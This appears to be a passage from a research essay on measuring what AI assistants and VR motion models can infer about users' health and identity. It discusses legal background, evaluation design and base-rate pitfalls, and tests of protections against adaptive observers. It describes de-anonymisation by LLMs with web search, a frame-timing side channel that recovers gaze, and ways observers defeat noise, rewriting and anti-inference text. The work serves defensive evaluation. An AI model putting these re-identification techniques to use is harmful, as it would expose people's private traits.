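European and Californian law treat data from the body differently from text, but both also cover some inferences. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, information about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics is biometric data if technical processing makes it capable of identifying that person. Article 9 prohibits companies from using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It gives the same protection to data about health and data that reveals religion or political opinions, whatever form the data takes, so it can cover a chat message. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that this protection extends to data that reveals such facts only indirectly. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, religion, political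 opinions or sexual orientation, but has no equivalent ban for text. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts gait patterns as biometric information if a company uses or intends to use them to establish identity. It treats the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive unless the company is their intended recipient, an exception that would probably apply to messages sent to an assistant. The act also counts inferences as personal information when a company draws them to create a profile of someone. Californians can limit how a company uses their sensitive information only if the company handles it to infer characteristics about them.

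An assistant may make an inference without anyone intending or recording it. In *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, Ogbogu (2026) argues that US privacy law is poorly suited to this because rights to see, correct or delete data depend on there being a record to find. He proposes extending the law to inferred information, which California's law already covers in part. He would also require companies that deploy large models to audit what those models can infer about people's health, finances and politics from ordinary use, and to publish the results for independent review.

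## How should an evaluation test for trait inference?

Someone would have to decide what to measure before companies could carry out the audits that Ogbogu proposes. A sound evaluation would separately measure whether a model can guess a user's illness when asked, whether it does so in ordinary use, and whether an email it writes gives the illness away even when it makes no guess, because a model may do one of these without the others. The evaluation would use real people whose traits the researchers have checked. It would also test any protection against observers who know how the protection works, which most headset studies have not done.

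### Four quantities to measure

| Quantity | How to measure it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model can infer when asked | Give it a user's conversations and ask for the attribute | Population guesses, a simple classifier and human readers |
| Default inference: what it infers when nobody asks | Search its memories, visible reasoning and replies for the attribute | The same search for users without the attribute |
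| Treatment: whether the inference changes its answers to the user | Put the same questions to the accounts of users with and without the attribute | Repeated answers from one account, and accounts with similar topics |
| Leakage to others: what its outputs reveal | Have readers guess the attribute from messages it writes for the user | Messages it writes without the sensitive information |

A single privacy score would hide differences between measures that matter in different situations. Capability matters to someone who fears that an employer could obtain their chat logs. Default inference and treatment matter to the person using the assistant, and leakage matters when the assistant writes to anyone else.

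Capability tests need attributes that someone can check. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked assistants, in separate requests, for facts and inferences about users they had a history of talking to. The assistants gave no answer about place of origin in 60% of cases when asked for facts, but they always described the user's personality when asked for inferences. About 73% of those descriptions got high ratings for accuracy. But people readily accept vague descriptions of their character that would fit almost anyone (the Barnum effect), so a user's feeling that a description fits is poor evidence that the model inferred anything.

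Inferences that a model makes by default are harder to observe, because asking it about the user may prompt a guess it wouldn't otherwise have made. An evaluator could instead look at the model's stored memories and count how many go beyond what the user said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes 80 people who used their right under EU data protection law to request their ChatGPT histories, then donated them to researchers. ChatGPT had created memories for 65 of them, in 1,058 conversations. An empty memory would not prove that the model infers nothing, since it could make the same guess again in each conversation.

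Researchers can measure how a model treats people by testing it through those people's own accounts. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), users asked a fixed set of questions through their ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, starting a new chat for each one. An evaluation of trait inference could compare the answers given to people with and without a condition. Each person would need to ask each question several times, because a model's answers vary even for one user. The evaluation would also need to compare people who discuss similar topics, because topic has explained much more of the variation in advice than demographic group has.

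An evaluator can test for leakage to others by starting with InferPriv's method of subtracting the guesses that readers would make anyway. Human readers should do some of the guessing, and the results should include both wrong and right guesses so that the evaluator can compare what recipients suspect with the facts.

### Recruiting people and choosing tasks

Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant can infer that a user has type 1 diabetes. They could recruit 300 people who have it and 300 who don't, matching the groups on age, sex, country and job. Otherwise the assistant could score well by recognizing older people or those with more free time to chat.

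A prescription or clinic letter could confirm a diagnosis, and an identity document could confirm someone's age. Religion and political views have no such proof, so researchers would have to rely on a confidential questionnaire. Participants should complete it before they see any guess about their traits, because a confident guess might influence their answers.

Each participant could then provide two kinds of conversation. The first is their existing chat history. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers guided people through requesting and donating their histories, and accepted only those with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This rule provides plenty of text but selects heavy users, so the results would overstate what an assistant could learn from someone who asks it a question once a month. The exported files also included names, phone numbers and email addresses.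 Researchers would have to remove these before a test, along with private details about people who never agreed to take part.

The other kind comes from set tasks, such as planning a week of dinners, complaining about a late parcel or comparing phones. If everyone does the same tasks, a model can't identify people with diabetes just because they ask about insulin. Headset researchers would get the same benefit from having all players play the same song. The tasks should not target the condition, because a task designed to reveal it would measure what a determined investigator could learn. Researchers can test that separately with a chatbot instructed to probe.

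Live studies are expensive, and small ones provide little evidence about groups. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) reports on 28 people who filled in a personality questionnaire and then completed three tasks with an assistant. Missing data reduced the number to 26, of whom 21 were men and 20 were aged 18 to 24. The study produced 78 conversations, but any result about women would depend on five people.

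### Marking what users have already said

Next, two people who know each participant's diagnosis should independently read each conversation and mark every passage that reveals it. They need to know the diagnosis to find all the clues, but they should not see the model's guesses. The model under test should not do the marking. Zaman and Garimella used the same model to remove self-descriptions and to guess traits, so if it missed a clue while filtering, it might also have failed to use that clue when guessing, even though another model might have used it.

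A scale works better than a yes-or-no mark. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) instructs a model to list a user's attributes and give each a confidence score. Scores of 0.9 or more are for attributes that the user stated explicitly or that are "very clear", 0.6 to 0.89 for clear implications or repeated hints, 0.3 to 0.59 for weak implications, and anything lower for speculation. A privacy test should split the top category into stated attributes and very clear ones. "I have type 1 diabetes" is a disclosure, whereas "my insulin pump is beeping again" requires a small inference, even if an obvious one.

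Wen and Li (2026) made a similar distinction in *AgentDoxx*, for which they built 822 invented interviews from public facts about real people. A model classified 30.8% of the facts as explicit in the interviews, 21.6% as indirectly conveyed and 47.6% as absent. A model that recovers a quarter of the facts might therefore be reading explicit statements, drawing inferences or both, and only a breakdown of its correct answers would show which.

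The evaluation should test the model on each user's conversations at least twice, once with the disclosures to measure how exposed the person is, and once without them to measure how much the model can infer. *GraphProfiler* (2026) tests inference without disclosures on real writing. Its test set contains 93,591 Reddit comments by 208 users who had stated their age or sex in the label beside their username, and the researchers removed comments that disclosed these facts directly.

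The people marking disclosures for removal have to check the assistant's replies too, because an assistant often repeats what a user has told it. Removing disclosures can also create new clues. If researchers delete 20 messages from each person with diabetes and none from anyone else, the gaps could reveal who has the disease. They can avoid this by deleting a similar number of messages, on similar subjects, from people in the comparison group.

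### What to compare the model with

The simplest comparison is with a population guess, which should use whatever the observer would already know. A test of whether a model can infer diabetes, for example, might compare it with a prediction from age, sex and country. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models' predictions of individuals' survey answers with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. In its first set of surveys, none of the models beat the table.

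A simple classifier based on word frequencies would show whether the result depends on anything specific to language models. It has to be trained on different people from those in the test. *AccretionLink* (2026) provides a good procedure. From 300 invented profiles, the study kept the 261 with at least eight comments and assigned 157 of them to training, 52 to calibration and 52 to testing. It fixed the split before fitting any model and used the test data only once, so nobody could adjust the method until it happened to do well on those 52 profiles.

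An evaluation should compare the model with human readers to show whether it can infer anything that an attentive person could not. The readers should have the same text and the same access to web search as the model. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that models were faster and more accurate than people at inferring attributes from invented social media profiles. Speed would matter even if people were equally accurate, because a company can have a model read a million chat histories but could not pay people to do the same.

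An evaluation should also have the model guess the trait without a conversation. In their benchmark of voice models, Wang and colleagues repeatedly asked each model about a speaker while giving it an empty recording, to find out which answers it tended to give regardless of the evidence. If a text model answers "no diabetes" for nearly every blank conversation, its correct answers about users without diabetes are little evidence that it inferred anything from their conversations.

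### Counting people and declined guesses

Each person should count once in the main result, however many conversations they provide, because conversations with the same person are not independent tests, just as a hundred recordings of one Beat Saber player are not. The result should also include a confidence interval. If a model is right about 42 of AccretionLink's 52 test profiles, or 81%, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 68% to 89%. With 300 people and a score of 80%, the range narrows to about 75% to 84%.

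Researchers should test the same people after one, ten and a hundred conversations to find out how accuracy changes as conversations accumulate. Comparing people who write a lot with people who write little would mix the effect of length with other differences between them. Wang and colleagues found that a model guessed slightly more attributes in longer mental health conversations, but length explained only about 4% of the variation in simulated conversations and 6% in real counselling. Those figures compare different conversations, each from a single occasion, and count guesses whether or not they were right, so they don't show how accuracy changes when one person returns for months.

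People may reveal much about themselves early in a conversation. In Wen and Li's interviews, the first of eight answers contained 47.7% of the facts that appeared in any answer, probably because people described their work there. Everyday requests have no such opening question, so facts could emerge at a quite different pace.

A model should also get credit for declining to guess when it has no good evidence. In the voice benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the speaker's income correctly in 35% of cases, and the best model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, in 61%. But Gemini refused to answer 46% of the time, while Qwen almost never refused. When they answered, Gemini was right about 64% of the time and Qwen about 61%. Accuracy alone would make Gemini look much worse at inferring income, when the main difference was how often it answered.

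One solution is to give one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and minus three for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, guessing earns an average of

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

points, which is above zero only when p is more than 75%. A model that knows how reliable its guesses are will therefore answer only when it is at least that sure. The penalty can be higher for accusations that would do more harm.

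Observers can also use a model's confidence to pick out its best guesses. Wen and Li had models with web search try to identify interviewees from their interviews and give a confidence level for each guess. For the six strongest configurations, precision was between 18% and 45% across all guesses, but between 89% and 97% across high-confidence guesses alone. Average accuracy would have hidden the risk to people the models identified with high confidence.

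A model that declines to answer may still have inferred the trait. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search. An evaluator who read only the final answers would miss these cases.

### Real and simulated users

Invented users cost little to create, and testing on them doesn't expose any real person's health information. They also allow comparisons that are impossible with real people. For example, InferPriv could add diabetes to an invented person's memories and then remove it, leaving everything else the same. For measuring leakage or treatment, that control justifies a considerable loss of realism.

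Simulated users are much less suitable for estimating how often a model would correctly infer the traits of real people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that language models playing survey respondents consistently exaggerated how closely people's answers follow their demographic group, which would make simulated users' traits too easy to guess.

An invented conversation can also seem realistic but reveal more or less about a person than a real one would. Wen and Li showed people 50 of their invented interviews and 50 real ones from Anthropic, and the readers told them apart 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the best models named the person behind 47% to 48% of the invented interviews, while the researchers could verify matches for only 43 of Anthropic's 1,250 real ones, or 3.4%. These rates are not directly comparable, because Wen and Li based their interviews on people with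 public web pages. Some correct matches to the real interviews may also have gone unverified, since nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were. Still, the gap is large enough to be a reason not to apply the rate for invented interviews to real users.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a compromise in which simulated users retell the events of real people's chat histories in those people's style. The researchers asked people to donate at least six months of conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the median history contained 364 sessions. Reviewers judged whether messages were faithful to the donor without knowing that some were the donor's own. This approach keeps the order and variety of a real life, but the simulation may still lose small accidental clues that an inference depends on.

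An evaluation should probably use real people for tests of capability and default inference, and simulated people for experiments that change a single fact. It could then check whether the simulated results hold in a smaller group of real users.

### When few users have the condition

Recruiting equal numbers of people with and without a condition makes a study more precise, but it also makes the model look far more useful to an observer than it would be in practice. Suppose a model detects 80% of people with a condition and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a study with equal groups, about 89% of the people it flags would have the condition. If 50 of an assistant's 1,000 users have the condition, the model would flag 40 of them and 95 other users, so only about 30% of the people it flags would have it.

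| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Do not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The model gives the right answer for 895 people, so its accuracy is 89.5%, below the 95% from answering "no" for everyone.

But its flags are still informative. Of the 135 people it flagged, 40 (about 30%) have the condition, compared with 5% of all users, so a flagged user is about six times as likely as the average user to have it. Only about 1% of the people it did not flag have the condition. An advertiser selling a treatment would find that list useful. An employer who acted on it would treat 95 healthy people as ill and expose the 40 who have the condition.

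Now suppose the researchers had tested the same model on 500 people with the condition and 500 without. It would flag 400 of the first group and 50 of the second, so 89% of its flags would be right. The model is the same in both cases, and only the mix of people has changed. In general,

share of flags that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where d is the share of people with the condition whom the model detects, f is the share of other people it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all users who have the condition. A study can measure d and f in two equal groups and then use this formula with a realistic value of p.

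For a rare condition, a small error in estimating f can greatly change the share of flags that are correct. If a model flagged 30 of the 300 people without the condition, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 14%. With p at 5% and d at 80%, the share of correct flags would be 37% at the low end of that range and 23% at the high end. If f were only 1%, the share would be about 81%. Researchers studying rare conditions should therefore spend much of their budget on testing people who do not have them, including people with similar illnesses, whom the model is most likely to confuse with those who have the condition.

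### Observers who know about the protection

Researchers can test a protection, such as adding noise to a motion stream or rewriting a user's messages, by repeating the evaluation with it switched on. The result depends heavily on what the observer knows about the protection. An unaware observer uses a model trained on unprotected data, while an adaptive observer knows which protection is in use and adjusts to it, for example by training a new model on protected data.

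Ibragimov and colleagues found that of 50 papers on protecting headset data, 26 tested only unaware observers, 11 tested only adaptive ones, five tested both, and eight fit none of these groups. So at most 16 papers tested a protection against someone trying to get round it. They recommend running both tests, which can be as simple as protecting only the test recordings for the unaware observer, and both the training and test recordings for the adaptive one.

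Training a model on protected recordings can greatly increase its accuracy against a protection. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* reports tests on 1,000 Beat Saber players, with ten recordings each for training and ten from a different session for testing. One of the protections was MetaGuard, which adds noise to body measurements such as height and wingspan. The strongest model identified 96.5% of players without protection. With MetaGuard, it identified 81.3% when trained only on unprotected recordings and 96.3% when trained on protected ones. It had learned to ignore the noisy measurements and use the rotation of the hands, which MetaGuard leaves unchanged.

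The new protection in that study, deep motion masking, did far better. It uses one model to recognize a player's action and another to recognize the player, then changes the movement so that the action stays the same but the movement looks like someone else's. No observer, adaptive or not, identified more than 4% of players. One adaptive model identified only 0.1%, compared with 3.7% for its unaware version, probably because the researchers had trained the masking against a model of the same design.

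That adaptive test was fairly weak. Each player got one false identity per session, and the observer trained on masked recordings from only one session, so it could learn that false identity but not what stays the same when the identity changes. An observer with the masking software and some unprotected recordings could make hundreds of masked versions of each player's recordings and look for what they have in common.

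In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) gave the observer this advantage. Their software makes small corrections to a person's joint positions in each frame of a full-body recording. They tested it on 40 people, far fewer than in the Beat Saber test, so chance was 2.5%. One model identified people in 75.4% of the original recordings and 10.4% of the corrected ones. After the researchers retrained that model on labelled recordings that the software had corrected, it reached 43.4%, and the strongest adaptive model reached 49.3%. They treat the adaptive figure as their main result and conclude that the software reduces identification but does not make anyone anonymous.

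An adaptive observer of text could do much the same by running a rewriting tool over messages from people with known traits and training a model to predict those traits from the output. It would take less work to tell a language model which tool the user has and what that tool tends to change.

### Protecting one channel

An observer may also bypass a protection by using a different source of information. Headset makers can withhold gaze data from applications or require the wearer's permission before sharing it. Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) showed in *EyeSpy* that an application may still be able to estimate gaze without that data.

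Some headsets save computing power by drawing the scene in full detail only where the wearer is looking, so the time needed to draw each frame depends slightly on the direction of gaze. Applications can see these times because developers need them to make games run smoothly. An application that controls what appears in the scene can use the times to work out roughly where the wearer is looking, without using the eye-tracking interface.

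The average eye-tracking error on a Meta Quest Pro was 4.4 degrees horizontally and 2.9 vertically, compared with 2 to 3 degrees for a typical headset eye tracker and about one degree for a desktop system. An error of four degrees is about 14 centimetres at a distance of two metres, so the tracker can show which advertisement or avatar someone is looking at but not which word they are reading.

Maynard and colleagues recovered gaze but did not infer anyone's traits from it, so their study is evidence only about access to gaze. They also built detectors that reliably flagged the method, with F1 scores of up to 0.99, but an observer who knew about a detector might vary the pattern to avoid it.

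Evaluators should list all the data a real application or assistant can still see after a protection is applied, and test what an observer can learn from all of it together. A permission prompt would pass a test that checked only whether applications could read the eye tracker, even though they might infer the same traits from other data. Similarly, a user might delete every message to an assistant about an illness while a stored memory, a calendar entry or a repeat order for medical supplies still points to it.

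### Noise, rewriting and usefulness

Random noise protects motion data poorly because a headset takes so many measurements that the errors can be averaged out. If each reading of a person's height has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the average of n readings has an error of σ/√n. With errors of two metres and 3,000 readings, or 100 seconds at 30 frames a second, the error of the average is under four centimetres. The identification model that Nair and colleagues tested used speeds and accelerations instead of height, but it could also combine many noisy measurements. It still identified over 90% of their 500 heavily recorded players when the errors had a standard deviation of five metres, enough to make an avatar's movements meaningless to other players. It is unclear from the paper whether the model was also trained on noisy recordings, so an observer who adapts to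 the noise might do even better.

Text contains far fewer clues, and a deleted clue can't be recovered. Yan and colleagues built a tool that finds the words a model relies on to infer a trait, then has a language model rewrite them. GPT-4o correctly inferred 70.6% of the attributes of SynthPAI's invented users from the original text, 33.9% after this tool rewrote it, and 41.9% after an older tool did.

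| Protection | Observer's task | No protection | Unaware observer | Strongest adaptive observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on body measurements (MetaGuard) | Identify one of 1,000 players | 96.5% | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| Deep motion masking | Identify one of 1,000 players | 96.5% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Corrections to joint positions | Identify one of 40 people | 75.4% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| Rewriting of text | Infer attributes of invented users | 70.6% | 33.9% | – |

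The last row has no adaptive figure because the observers were ready-made models with the usual instructions, not models trained on rewritten text. The tasks also differ too much to show whether rewriting text works better or worse than masking motion.

The average for rewriting hides large differences between attributes. In a test with an older Llama model, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location and from 79% to 53% for gender, which is close to chance. For income it fell only from 51% to 41%. A place name is easy to remove, but signs of income may be spread throughout someone's writing.

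Yan and colleagues also tried adding text to the end of a message to make a model refuse to guess. This reduced accuracy to nearly zero on several open models. Accuracy was about 14% when they scored each refusal as a random guess, which an observer could always make. An adaptive observer could delete the added text, so this protection should not be the only one used.

Observers with web search are harder to protect against. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews whose subjects models could already identify and masked the names of people, places and organizations. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. The choice of observer also matters. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini identified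 22.5% of people across a range of protections, GPT-5.1 15.9% and Gemini 3 Flash 11.8%, though the order changed for some settings. A protection tested against only one model may seem effective just because that model is poor at identifying people.

Every protection also makes the data less useful in some way, and the right measure of that loss depends on what the data is for. Masking Beat Saber recordings changed players' scores by only 0.7% on average, but it moved the sword's cut by about 6.5 centimetres, which would be unacceptable in remote surgery. A program that recognizes actions was right 89.1% of the time on Carr and colleagues' original recordings. On the corrected ones, it was right 83.9% of the time after retraining, but only 37.0% without it. Yan and colleagues had a language model score rewritten text for meaning, readability and invented content. Their tool got about 87 out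 of 100, against 88 for the older one. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, the strongest random changes to text protected people best but could make the text difficult to read.

Automatic measures may miss what users care about. In *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, 286 people watched recordings altered by noise, smoothing or a lower frame rate, which shifted the movements by an average of 1 to 11 centimetres. Their own ratings of a recording explained much more of their willingness to share it than the size of the shift did. This is partly to be expected, since someone who says they trust a protection is likely to say they would use it. But people who try a protection can at least report problems that a distance in centimetres doesn't show, such as a twitching avatar. In Ibragimov and colleagues' review, only ten of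 the 30 papers on protections that operate during use included a user study.

Most of these tests also don't measure what matters to someone who wants to keep their health private. Of the 50 papers on protection, 42 tried to prevent recognition and only six dealt with health. Software can hide someone's identity without hiding their health, although "Deep Motion Masking" argues that hiding identity must also hide any traits that could help to identify them. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, and a yes-or-no trait provides at most one. If masking hid everything about Marta's movements except her tremor, and half of the 1,000 players had one, an observer's chance of picking her out would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The masking would pass almost any identification test even though it revealed her tremor.
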